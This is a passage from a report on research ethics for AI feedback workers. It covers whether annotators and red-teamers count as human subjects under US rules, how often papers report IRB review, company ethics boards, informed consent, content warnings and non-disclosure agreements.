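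More basically, researchers often can't do the task themselves. Kim and colleagues needed red-teamers who had experienced the prejudice they were testing for. Developers who want feedback from people of many countries or political views can't get it from their own staff. In these projects the worker's identity is one of the task's requirements, so the second premise fails. The argument works best for routine labelling, where any competent person would give much the same answer.

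### Harmless experiments, and who may exempt them

Even if workers are human subjects, the study they take part in may be exempt from most of the rule. The most relevant exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, painless, harmless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under various noise conditions.

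The study must also meet one of three conditions on data:

- The researchers record the answers in a way that does not readily reveal who gave them.
- A leak would not reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- An IRB carries out a limited review, which checks privacy and confidentiality.

An experiment on people who rank recipes would easily qualify, but one on people who label beheadings or write racist insults should not, because the researcher has every reason to expect the task to offend them. Shmueli and colleagues add that sensitive content may exceed "minimal risk", roughly the level of harm or discomfort in daily life or routine examinations. The full IRB would then have to review the study, instead of one or two experienced members using a faster procedure. The most disturbing studies therefore get the closest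 review, but only if the workers count as human subjects.

HHS states that the regulations do not require anyone other than the investigator to take part in deciding whether a study is exempt. An institution could let researchers fill in a checklist, file it and begin at once. This contradicts the claim by Kaushik and colleagues that only an IRB can make the decision, and that researchers who start without its review break the rules even if the study would have qualified. However, the department's research protections office has long advised against letting investigators decide entirely on their own, because they have a conflict of interest.

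Although the guidance cites section numbers from before the 2018 revision, the current text of the regulations supports it. Section 46.109(a), the provision that Kaushik and colleagues rely on, requires IRBs to review exempt research only where limited review is a condition of the exemption.

Shmueli and colleagues also wrongly say that only an IRB can grant exemptions. The survey researchers' association they quote in support says that an official named by the institution may also decide, so an exemption does not prove that an independent committee looked at the study. Their practical advice is still sound, because a university can be stricter than the federal rule, and a researcher who ignores its policy would be in trouble with the university.

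### One project under the different readings

Suppose a university team with a federal grant pays crowdworkers to rank chatbot answers and then keeps finding new uses for them.

| What the team does | If the information must be about the workers | If any interaction counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model on the rankings | Workers are not subjects | Subjects, probably exempt |
| Tests whether workers' politics predict their rankings | Subjects, probably exempt | Subjects, probably exempt |
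| Randomly assigns workers to different warnings | Subjects, exempt only if the material is mild | Subjects, exempt only if the material is mild |
| Collects politics and rankings, and releases them under anonymous IDs without studying the workers | Probably not subjects | Subjects |
| A second team studies the workers in the released data | Not subjects | Not subjects |

The workers become human subjects when the team starts to study their politics, even though they still rank the same answers for the same pay. The researchers may not have to ask about politics, because Mechanical Turk lets them select workers by political affiliation, age, financial situation and other traits. A leak that linked names to politics could damage someone's reputation or job prospects, so to claim an exemption, the team would probably need either to record the data anonymously or to accept limited IRB review.

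The experiment with warnings is an intervention because the team changes what workers see to measure the effect. If some workers saw gruesome pictures without a warning only because of the experiment, a researcher could not convincingly argue that the exemption applies because a warning is harmless. If the team also misled workers about the purpose, the exemption would require the workers to have agreed beforehand to be misled.

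### The two loopholes

The bottom two rows of the table show the first loophole that Kaushik and colleagues identify. One team met the workers but did not study them, and a second team studied them without ever meeting them or being able to identify them. The workers would have been human subjects if the same team had met and studied them.

Several groups paid crowdworkers to write questions, answers and sentence pairs, and released the results with anonymous worker IDs. In 2019, Geva and colleagues used these datasets to test whether a model trained on some workers' text would perform well on text by others. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a given passage. Kaushik and colleagues doubt that either the data collection or the later analysis required IRB review.

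Anonymous IDs protect people from some uses of the data, but not from what happens during collection, when a researcher may show them disturbing material or pressure them to continue. In one project, crowdworkers provoked a chatbot into unsafe responses, and the researchers classified the types of offensive language in the conversations. Kaushik and colleagues note that someone could use such data to infer how inclined or able individual workers were to use particular kinds of abuse.

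The threshold for treating data as identifiable is also high. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that even a genome sequence is not readily identifiable under the rule once researchers remove details such as names and addresses. By that standard, a file of rankings under code numbers is hardly identifiable either. The regulation requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and to assess techniques that could reveal people's identities. Models that recognise an author from a few sentences would be an obvious technique to assess.

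The gap may be wider than Kaushik and colleagues suggest. They note that a later study still involves human subjects under the rule's definition as long as its data identify people. But the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available. If researchers carelessly publish real worker IDs, those who later use the data could therefore have few more obligations than if the IDs had been anonymous.

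Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the definition of a human subject, so that it would apply when a researcher obtains information through contact with someone and "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" it. The team that collected the data would then need IRB approval if it planned to publish data that others could use to study the workers, even if the data were anonymized. Teams that later used the data would not need approval unless they tried to re-identify people.

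The amendment would sensibly put the review where the contact with workers happens. It may not be necessary, since Kaushik and colleagues themselves describe "use" as the broadest of the existing terms, and publishing a dataset for other scientists looks like a use of it. Official guidance that publication counts as use could achieve much the same without a new regulation.

Either change would cover a lot of research. Geva and colleagues needed only text and worker ID codes to study the workers, so almost any dataset with such codes could qualify. Some teams would presumably delete the codes to avoid the paperwork. Other scientists could then not check whether a dataset mostly reflects the habits of a few prolific annotators.

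Restricting access to the data is another possibility. In December 2025 the US National Institutes of Health asked for comments on proposed common rules for which participants' data should be under controlled access (NIH, 2025). Controlled access lets an institution check who wants the data and why. It would not help workers who were harmed while the data was being collected.

A single team can use the second loophole. The researchers collect rankings and information about the workers, but analyse only the rankings in their first study. They then remove the identities and submit a second study, which analyses the information about the workers. It may be that neither study needs approval, although a single study with the same questions would. Adding "releases" to the definition would not close this loophole, because the team releases nothing.

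Kaushik and colleagues suggest that IRBs review the whole portfolio of connected studies, an idea they take from drug development. Researchers would describe all the data they plan to collect and the questions they might later ask. As Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge, this is difficult because machine-learning researchers often think of their questions after seeing the data. These researchers would have to return to the IRB as their plans changed.

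Portfolio review would catch a team that planned the split from the start and said so. It would be less useful if a team hid its plans, or if an honest team might think of its new question only after the workers had gone. A simpler approach would be to decide based on what the team collects. If a team stores workers' political views alongside their rankings for research purposes, an IRB could reasonably treat the workers as subjects straight away, without predicting what anyone will analyse.

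Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) make a related proposal for AI in healthcare, in which the level of review would depend on a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. This suits medical software, which usually becomes riskier as it gets closer to patients. But feedback work can be riskier early on, because annotators and red-teamers may see the worst material before the developer has made the model safe.

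### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain has no general statute that requires ethics review for all research on people. Specific laws require it for clinical trials of medicines and for intrusive research on adults who cannot consent, and the National Health Service has its own review system for research with patients. For other research, universities and funders generally require review through their own policies. PRISM's participants could complain to a committee at Oxford, but a British company that collected the same preferences with its own money would normally have no legal duty to set one up.

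The European Union requires ethics review for clinical trials of medicines and checks the ethics of research projects it funds. National laws govern much of the other research. The EU's AI Act provides for informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. This provision would rarely protect someone who ranks ordinary chatbot answers for a vendor.

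Data protection law is much broader in both places, applying to companies as well as universities, whether or not a project is research. Coded worker records generally remain personal data for anyone who can link the codes back to people, so the original team still has duties after replacing names with numbers. But these laws mainly govern what an organisation does with information, and would not ordinarily require a committee to consider whether a person should be shown a picture of a corpse.

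More specific European guidance is voluntary so far. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) reports that a forum of member states and research organisations released a third version of its guidelines on generative AI in research in May 2026. These voluntary guidelines still influence European universities and funders.

### The planned revision of the Common Rule

HHS is revising the Common Rule. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) quotes an official notice saying the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". The department wants to reduce paperwork, focus protection on high-risk activities and change the definition of "undue influence". HHS had not published the proposed text when Gill wrote in September 2026. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn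 and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026) still described the changes as plans on October 28, and said they would let more researchers bypass review.

Both articles come from opponents of the administration, and they predict weaker protection with more confidence than is justified before the rule is published. Their concern is still reasonable, because the notice itself describes the expected benefits as deregulatory. The effect on feedback workers would depend on the details. A looser definition of undue influence could make it easier to recruit poor people for unpleasant tasks with payments they can't easily refuse. But a real shift towards high-risk activities could give IRBs more time for studies of disturbing material and less reason to examine studies of puzzles and recipes.

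The passages that Gill quotes do not mention privately funded companies or the meaning of "about". Any change may also take years. HHS first asked for comments on the previous revision in July 2011, and most of that revision's requirements did not become compulsory until January 2019.

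## How often do researchers and AI companies seek ethics review?

The law leaves much of the decision about ethics review to universities and companies. Researchers who use crowdworkers seldom mention ethics review in their papers, although reporting has improved at some conferences. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for AI companies, so most of the evidence about them comes from their own statements.

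### The count from 2015 to 2020

The usual baseline comes from Shmueli and colleagues, who reviewed all 6,776 papers accepted at three leading language-technology conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) over six years. Of the 703 papers that used crowdworkers, 122 (17%) mentioned payment and 14 (2%) mentioned that an IRB had approved or exempted the work.

| Year | Papers using crowdworkers | Mention payment | Mention an IRB |
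|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 59 | 4 (7%) | 0 |
| 2016 | 82 | 15 (18%) | 0 |
| 2017 | 57 | 12 (21%) | 3 (5%) |
| 2018 | 136 | 17 (13%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2019 | 189 | 32 (17%) | 5 (3%) |
| 2020 | 180 | 42 (23%) | 5 (3%) |

Too few papers mentioned IRBs to show much of a trend. The share that did was 1.5% in the first three years and 2.2% in the last three. More papers mentioned payment, but many of them gave only the price per task or the cost of the whole dataset, so readers can't tell what workers earned per hour.

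A paper that doesn't mention an IRB may still have had approval, and under some readings of the rules, much of this labelling didn't need it. But the fact that almost no papers mention an IRB probably reflects what researchers were taught. Shmueli and colleagues quote a Carnegie Mellon course that taught students that "paid labeling does not require IRB approval". Payment doesn't determine whether work needs approval, since researchers routinely pay human subjects too.

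The course also advised students to consider seeking ethics approval if they might want to publish. Whether they can wait to seek it depends on the university. The University of Michigan lets students apply for permission to use their data if a class project later turns into research. Winthrop University does not approve studies retroactively, so its students may have to collect the data again.

### Newer counts

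In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) did a similar count for NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. They compared these with CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and with Springer's psychology journals. They also separated out studies of the crowdworkers' own behaviour.

| Venue | Years | All crowdsourcing papers that mention ethics review | Behavioural studies that mention it |
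|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2018–22 | 6 of 128 (5%) | 0 of 9 |
| NeurIPS | 2018–21 | 15 of 143 (10%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| CHI | 2022 | 28 of 66 (42%) | 23 of 49 (47%) |
| Springer psychology | 2021 | 193 of 268 (72%) | 186 of 254 (73%) |

The gap between NeurIPS and CHI almost disappears among behavioural studies. Of the other 121 NeurIPS papers, in which crowdworkers mostly rated the output of models, only five (4%) mentioned review. This suggests that many machine-learning researchers think of ethics review when they study people, but don't consider raters to be study subjects. The type of task can't fully explain the differences in reporting, because psychologists reported review much more often than NeurIPS authors even for behavioural work.

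NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021 that asked authors about wages and IRB approval. The share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed payment rose from 12% to 54% in a year, while the share that mentioned an IRB went from 18% to 19%. Payment disclosure probably rose more because authors can look up what they paid workers just before the deadline, but can't get IRB approval that late if they never applied.

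A later count gives a much higher figure for NeurIPS. For *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to read every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021–22) and AAAI (2021–23). Among papers that collected new data from people, 53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI reported independent ethical review.

The NeurIPS reporting rates of 19% and 54% are not directly comparable, so they do not establish that reporting rose. McKee included volunteers and other participants besides crowdworkers, and covered an additional year. The language model may also have mistaken the checklist's standard wording about IRB approval for a report that a team had obtained it. McKee calls the analysis exploratory and recommends pairing the automated method with expert review.

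Reporting is also low outside machine learning. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) audited papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of a leading conference on data visualisation. Only 26 papers, or 13.8% of those with human participants, satisfactorily reported both ethics approval and informed consent. Six of the 26 also gave an approval number, and five of those had authors from a research group that helped write the audit.

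No one seems to have directly repeated the 2015–2020 count for language technology. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that reporting about annotation had improved, though papers often still left out pay. It tracked seven aspects of reporting, but ethics review was not one of them.

A newer count should be possible for EMNLP, which published the checklists for all the papers it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the answers from 3,214 of them, and one question asks about ethics approval. A count based on ticked boxes could overstate ethics review more easily than one based on descriptions in the papers themselves.

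### What conferences ask

Conferences disagree on whether annotators are human subjects. ICLR's code of ethics, quoted by Hawkins and Mittelstadt, lists annotators as an example of human subjects, and under the code, authors should assess and report whether they need approval. According to McKee, the checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the language-technology conferences, treats annotators and human subjects as different groups. A researcher who submits the same project to both could therefore have to describe the same workers differently.

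On the current NeurIPS checklist, authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to two relevant items and add a short justification for each. Item 14, reproduced in *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), covers whether the paper gives the full instructions to participants and details of any compensation. Under its guidance, workers should earn at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. Item 15 covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether they obtained IRB approval or an equivalent.

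"N/A" means that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects, and authors decide for themselves whether it applies. The form does not require an approval letter, and authors must leave their institution's name out of the first submission to keep peer review anonymous. A reviewer who doubts a "Yes" therefore can't contact the board that supposedly gave the approval.

Some answers contradict their justifications. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) answers "Yes" to item 15 but gives "Not applicable" as the justification. This is probably a slip in a paper that had no participants, but a count of "Yes" answers would be of little use unless someone also read the justifications.

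The same problem appears on a larger scale at EMNLP. The ACL checklist first asks a general question about human participants, and authors who answer "No" or "N/A" can skip explanations about instructions, pay, consent, ethics approval and demographics. Jinnath and Zhao found logical contradictions between general and detailed answers in 6% of checklists. They judged 44.9% of the justifications for "No" answers poor because they were very short or empty.

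Authors also have a reason to tick "Yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of more than 10,000 submissions in which papers with more "Yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful researchers write better papers, but an author who hears of the result still has little incentive to admit that a study had no review.

Springer's journals have a rule that is easier to verify, which requires authors to name the committee that approved or exempted the study and give the reasons for any exemption. Yet Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that only about 11% of AI papers in Springer journals that mentioned Amazon Mechanical Turk reported a review. The rule evidently has little effect if editors don't enforce it.

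### Different answers for similar work

Recent ethics statements show how differently research teams handle small annotation projects. The examples below illustrate the range of approaches but not how common each one is.

For *Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026), four temporary workers scored the attitudes that online texts expressed towards people and topics. Most of the texts were Reddit posts, newspaper comments and tweets about a French election, but some came from supporters of ISIS and from misogynist forums. Because the texts could be toxic and might affect the workers' mental health, the team obtained approval from both an IRB and a human research protection office. The workers signed consent forms and spent about 20 hours a week on the task for eight weeks, at $15 an hour.

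At Ohio State University, three linguistics students checked factual claims in chatbot conversations for *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025). They gave informed consent, completed a short training, and received $200 for less than seven hours of annotation. The university's ethics board ruled that the planned work was not human subjects research.

*MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that its researchers sought no ethics review because they kept no personal data, used only published abstracts and posed no risk to participants. They paid three people with biomedical training $50 an hour to judge 120 pairs of medical answers, where one answer in each pair contained a fabricated detail. The annotators consented during a call in which the researchers explained the study.

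That assessment of the risk is believable. But Kwok and colleagues also used the annotators' answers to measure how well experts can spot fabrications, and found that the experts did barely better than chance. That is arguably information about the annotators, and collecting information about people can make them human subjects. The case for review is therefore at least as strong here as at Ohio State, where the researchers mainly used the students' labels to test software. A board would probably have exempted the medical study quickly, but someone with no stake in the results would have made the decision.

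Other teams answer "N/A" to the question about crowdsourcing and human subjects because co-authors did the work. *TherapyGym* (2026), a test of therapy chatbots, gave this answer because the two licensed therapists who annotated its conversations were co-authors, as did *EHRNote-ChatQA*, whose data was reviewed by 11 medical experts who were also co-authors. Co-authors usually know what a project is for and have some say in it, which is a good reason to treat them differently from crowdworkers. But distressing material is no easier for them to read, and a junior co-author may find it hard to refuse a senior one.

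*JMed48k* (2026) answered "N/A" to the question about ethics review because a professional vendor's staff did only quality control, checking text that software had extracted from Japanese medical licensing exams. Proofreading exam questions is unlikely to harm anyone, but the answer is more worrying as a precedent. If handing work to a vendor is enough to make the question inapplicable, a team could give the same answer when the work involves reading descriptions of child abuse.

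Even when a paper reports following ethics guidelines, it may be unclear whether an ethics committee approved the research. *PaperCritic* (2026), a project on AI reviewers of scientific papers, reports that its human studies complied with the guidelines of an institutional ethics committee. Researchers can judge their own compliance without seeking the committee's approval.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends that a review board either approve such data collection or determine that it is exempt. Where no board has authority, it advises researchers to follow the usual IRB practices, including obtaining consent and warning about offensive content. Friedman's, Lewis's and Kwok's teams all obtained consent and paid their annotators, so skipping review does not necessarily mean neglecting people. The workers whose study had two approvals earned the lowest hourly rate of the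 three groups, so review does not guarantee good pay.

### What AI companies have committed to

Microsoft Research set up its own Ethics Review Program in 2013, and DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, set up its own Institutional Review Committee in 2019, according to McKee, who works at Google DeepMind.

In its 2022 paper on the dialogue agent Sparrow, DeepMind also reported that an independent ethics committee had reviewed the study design, including the pay, and that participants had given informed consent. Participants compared Sparrow's answers and tried to make it break its rules, so the review covered both preference data and red-teaming. A statement about one named study is better evidence than a general promise, but this one doesn't include what changes, if any, the committee asked the researchers to make.

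OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red-teaming acknowledged that the work can harm people psychologically, and recommended mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Recommending these protections doesn't show that each red-teamer received them. The recommendations concern outside experts whom the company recruits to test its models, not a vendor's labellers like those at Sama.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large AI companies, published guidelines in 2022 for companies that buy data work. They ask companies to:

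- pay all workers at least the local living wage
- run a pilot before starting the full project
- choose workers who are suited to the task
- give them clear, tested instructions
- set up a regular way for workers to communicate with the company

DeepMind worked with the Partnership to try out the guidelines. The guidelines cover everyday problems that an ethics committee might never see, such as confusing instructions that cause a worker to lose pay. But they are voluntary, and a company can endorse them without letting anyone check its vendors.

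Anthropic's contracts with crowdwork platforms include wellness standards. To know whether platforms follow them, an outsider would need to see inspection results and find out whether Anthropic has ever dropped a platform for failing to meet them. Workers' accounts would also help, since platforms have a reason to report no problems.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models and is part of the Department of Commerce, which has adopted the Common Rule. Any human subjects research it conducts must therefore follow the rule, although routine model tests by its own staff may not count as such research. Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, but Britain has no general legal duty of ethics review, so the institute's testers depend largely on internal policy. The legal position in each country does not show how often an ethics committee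 has examined the risks to red-teamers.

### Should AI companies have review boards?

The strongest argument for company ethics boards is that they can ask questions before anyone is exposed to harm. For example, before OpenAI sent the first passages of text to Sama's workers in Nairobi, a board could have required written answers about daily targets and individual counselling, which workers and managers later disputed. It could also have asked how moving to harmless material would affect a worker's pay.

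McKee adds that participants are in an especially weak position when the researcher is a large technology company. Even if a confidentiality agreement lets people report harm, its legal language may frighten them into keeping quiet. Workers who can't easily complain afterwards have a greater need for someone to review the project beforehand.

The experience of universities offers limited support for ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues cite research that found few glaring ethical lapses in the United States after 1974, when the government began to formalise the review system, but they also say that the effectiveness of IRBs is difficult to assess. Public attitudes and professional training have changed since then too, so IRBs alone can't explain why there were so few lapses.

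Critics complain that IRBs are slow, and McKee reports that many people think US boards pay more attention to procedure than to real ethical questions. Shmueli and colleagues worry most about universities that have no quick route for low-risk studies, where a researcher might wait weeks for permission to have someone label nouns. These concerns are a good argument against sending every task to a full committee, but a much weaker one against reviewing a contract that will have dozens of people reading about sexual violence for months. A short screening form could separate the two kinds of work, as long as someone outside the project reads it.

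Another objection is that review boards may not know what the latest models can do. McKee accepts this and suggests that researchers also ask their colleagues for comments. Red-teamers are exposed to what the model produces, so a board that underestimates the model will underestimate the risk to them. Company boards should do better because they can consult staff who know the system.

Putting employees on an ethics board makes it less independent. McKee's own standard is that reviewers should have no conflicting interest in the outcome, such as a chance to gain financially. Employees who own shares in an AI company would seem to fail that test whenever a review could delay a product. A company could give outside members a majority and the power to stop a project rather than just advise on it, with staff present to explain the technology.

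IRBs also do little about low wages, but a company can give its own review board a wider remit. DeepMind's committee reviewed pay for Sparrow, and McKee wants researchers to consider paying a living wage, with partial payment for people who withdraw early. A board could check pay for each project, but it would be a poor substitute for a labour inspector, who can examine payslips and order an employer to pay what it owes.

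The hardest problem may be deciding which work an ethics board reviews. Companies can avoid ethics review by describing feedback work as product improvement. McKee calls this the "nongeneralizable" defence, and replies that many AI companies say they want to make AI safe and beneficial for humanity, a much broader aim than improving one product. However, a company's mission statement is weak evidence of why it commissioned a particular batch of labels.

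McKee's definition of a participant is more useful. It covers living people who "provide or contribute information to researchers", whether or not the information is about them, so an annotator who ranks chatbot answers would count. A company could go further and require review whenever a task involves disturbing material, whether or not it calls the task research, and whether its own staff or a vendor's workers do it. Otherwise, its board might review a small study that researchers plan to publish but never hear about the much larger labelling contract behind the product.

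## Do feedback workers give informed consent?

Feedback workers agree to do the work, usually by signing a contract or clicking a button. In research ethics, agreement counts as informed consent only if people have the relevant information, understand it and are free to refuse. Paid feedback work can fall short on all three conditions, and on the evidence so far, it seems to meet the freedom to refuse least well.

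### What researchers must tell participants

Under the Common Rule, as set out in the current Code of Federal Regulations, researchers must tell each participant:

- that the study is research, what it is for, what participants will do and how long it will take
- any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts
- any benefits to participants or other people
- how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential
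- whether others may later use the data with names removed
- whom to contact with questions or after an injury
- that taking part is voluntary, and that people can refuse or stop at any time without penalty

If the study involves more than minimal risk, the researchers must also explain whether injured participants can get compensation or medical treatment. Where appropriate, they must pass on new findings that might affect people's willingness to continue.

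Researchers have to begin with a short summary of the main reasons for and against taking part, in language participants understand, and give them a chance to discuss it. They can't just hand over a list of facts. They also can't ask participants to give up legal rights or to release anyone from liability for negligence. Commercial contracts are less restricted. The TikTok moderator, for example, was bound by an arbitration agreement.

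Many university annotation studies don't have to meet this standard either, because they are exempt or because an IRB has waived consent, as it can for some minimal-risk research.

### How paid tasks compare

Nobody appears to have checked a representative sample of commercial tasks against this list. The most direct evidence comes from *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), which is based on one-hour individual sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three employees of crowdwork platforms. Participants described tasks they had done, designed or managed, and proposed ways to disclose risk. They then criticised the researchers' mock-ups, which varied in how specific the warnings were, how much control workers had over what they saw, and how much help designers got in writing warnings.

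All participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, most came through referrals, and people who had left the work were probably underrepresented. The study can therefore show what goes wrong but not how often, and it doesn't cover workers like Sama's in Nairobi.

A worker might first want to know who the work is for. Sama's labellers could at least ask OpenAI's researchers questions, but a freelancer several contractors away from the AI company may not know its name. The Common Rule doesn't list the sponsor's name among the required disclosures, but it does require telling people whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. Many people would want to know whether the images they label will train a medical tool or a weapon.

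Descriptions of the material are unreliable. Scale AI and the Schuster plaintiffs disagree about whether workers received proper warnings. One worker in Qian and colleagues' study found a task upsetting although the designer had not presented it as sensitive. Few workers in the study could remember a platform asking about their tolerance for sensitive content when they joined. Salaried staff can be surprised too. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed had expected "a really easy job", and several wanted better warnings about the activities, the content and its likely effects.

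Leaving is even harder. A worker told Qian and colleagues that parts of one task were far too sensitive, but said, "I had no option than to complete it". Others worried about losing pay or damaging their reputation on the platform if they stopped. Sama's labellers would have lost their bonus if they had moved to harmless material. Consent to screen monitoring or biometric checks can be equally meaningless if the alternative is losing the job.

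### Why task designers leave out the details

Several designers feared that detailed warnings would put workers off. One expected most workers to switch on a filter for sensitive tasks if they had one, leaving too few people to do the work. But if many workers would refuse a task once they knew what was in it, those who accept it now are not giving informed consent. Another designer made roughly this point, saying that the first duty is to describe the task accurately.

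Workers wouldn't learn much from a bare label such as "sensitive content". One designer took "sensitive" to mean private information about workers, and another thought of the nudity and violence warnings on Netflix. A platform executive suggested giving odds instead, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of harmful content. That would be more useful, provided the odds cover the whole job. If each item independently carries a 1% risk, someone who labels 200 items a day has about an 87% chance of seeing that kind of content at least once that day.

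Even an accurate description of a task may not be enough for workers to understand what they are agreeing to. One worker realised only after a task had shown a violent fight that they never wanted to see people getting injured. Others had grown used to harmful material, and one designer worried that numbness stops people from noticing how they are doing. Workers therefore need to be able to change their minds after starting.

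Qian and colleagues propose that platforms:

- prepare workers for sensitive tasks when they sign up, and let them revise their preferences later
- help designers write specific warnings, for instance with AI-suggested keywords and severity ratings
- pay people for the part they have completed if they stop because of the content
- invite feedback on warnings, perhaps for pay, without requiring it from someone who has just had a distressing experience

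These ideas came from interviews, and the study didn't test them on real tasks. Partial payment looks the most promising because it directly reduces the pay workers lose by leaving. Clients could still get something for their money, since one designer said that data from people who stopped early would be useful. Filters are less certain to help. Some workers wanted to block particular subjects, but others preferred to judge each task from its warning because a filter might leave them with less work.

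### Consent in recent annotation studies

Academic projects often give people more information. In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026) published the full information sheet for raters who judged whether AI-written passages contained harmful bias. The researchers told raters the purpose of the study and the one yes-or-no question they would answer for each passage. They warned raters about stereotypes and offensive language, and said they could stop at any time without penalty. They also promised not to collect names, email addresses or IP addresses, and to report only combined results.

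This is clearer than what many of Qian and colleagues' workers described, but the sheet omitted how long the task would take and what it paid. It directed questions and concerns to "the study organizer" without giving a name or an institution. PRISM's consent form, by contrast, named contacts for complaints. Shen and colleagues present their rating study as exempt, so they may not have had to supply every item on the federal list.

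Other projects gave more specific warnings. For *GENDIS* (2026), annotators labelled YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria. They knew beforehand that they might see sexism, misogyny, transphobia, sexualised language and references to gender-based violence. A survivor of such violence can decide whether to take part more easily with that list than with the words "offensive content". The annotators could also take breaks, mark a comment "unsure" and contact the team about distressing cases.

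Workers' understanding can also improve after they sign. Friedman and colleagues hired four temporary workers, who discussed difficult examples with the researchers in group sessions and helped refine the definitions they were applying. The sessions helped the quality of the data, but they also gave workers a regular chance to raise problems.

Personal questions can distress feedback workers, as can the material they label. Participants in *Activating the Annotator* (2026) knew that they would label potentially offensive posts and that they could withdraw at any time. The study also invited them to talk about their own experiences of marginalisation, and several disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. Its ethics statement mentions telling participants about the offensive posts but not about these personal questions. The researchers did limit the length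 of the conversation, end it with a wind-down and avoid pressing people who gave little detail on sensitive subjects.

### Do content warnings protect people?

A warning might prepare people emotionally for disturbing material, or it might help them avoid it. Experiments offer little support for either idea. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined the results of 12 studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* summarises what they found:

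| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | Higher |
| Distress, fear or anxiety afterwards | 9 | No difference |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | No difference |
| Understanding a text | 3 | No difference |

*A nervous wait* reports three further studies of the blurred screens that Instagram puts over sensitive images. People who saw the screens became more anxious, whether or not they saw the negative images underneath. The screens did not reduce the effect of the images.

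Most people also choose to view distressing material when they could avoid it. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) cites earlier research in which about 85% of participants uncovered a screened negative image. For *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (2021), Kimble, Flack and colleagues asked 355 students to read a passage about physical and sexual assault, and more than 96% did so even though they could have read a harmless one instead. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study that found the same pattern outside the laboratory. In that study, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week, and nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still chose to view the content, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it.

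Victoria Bridgland worked on several of these studies, so they are not fully independent, but Kimble and colleagues, a separate team, got a similar result. A bigger problem is that the participants were deciding whether to look at an image or a passage, with almost nothing at stake. A worker may be deciding whether to spend weeks on such material, and needs the money. The exact percentages probably don't apply to workers, but the studies do suggest that task designers may be overestimating how many workers a frank warning would deter.

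Companies should still give warnings, because people can't consent to something they don't know about. There is also no good emotional reason to keep the warnings vague. In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025), people who read a short description of the hidden image were no more distressed than people who saw only a general warning.

But if a warning does not make the exposure less distressing, its value to workers depends almost entirely on whether they can act on it. It gives them a real choice if they can switch to another task at the same pay, but if they can't afford to refuse, it only adds some anxiety beforehand and gives the company evidence that it disclosed the risk. One platform employee interviewed by Qian and colleagues said that an opt-in statement "gives the company or the employer some cover".

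The diary study also casts doubt on task designers' common assumption that workers who would be badly affected will avoid the task. A company that wants to protect these workers may need to screen for trauma symptoms, as the Korean red-teaming study did, or limit everyone's exposure. *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, limited annotators to 50 items a day and held a daily 15-minute well-being session. Nobody has shown that 50 is the right number, but a cap also limits exposure for people who ignore warnings.

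### What non-disclosure agreements do to consent

AI companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Annotators may see unreleased models or other people's private data, and red-teamers find faults that someone could exploit. But a strict non-disclosure agreement makes it harder to give informed consent, because people considering the job can't hear from those who have done it. Workers who have signed one may also feel unable to ask a partner or a doctor whether they should continue.

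Companies seldom publish these agreements, so it is hard to tell how many actually forbid such conversations. Pendse and colleagues think workers may still be free to talk about their feelings, but a worker without a lawyer may not want to test that.

Secrecy can also affect therapy. All 67 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, and 48 had used it. One interviewee called the workplace sessions a waste because they excluded problems outside work. If that person's agreement also ruled out describing the job to an outside therapist, they could not tell either therapist the whole story, even though a job like this can cause insomnia and arguments at home. Gauthier and colleagues found a link between secrecy about the job and worse symptoms, which fits this concern, although unwell people may simply talk less.

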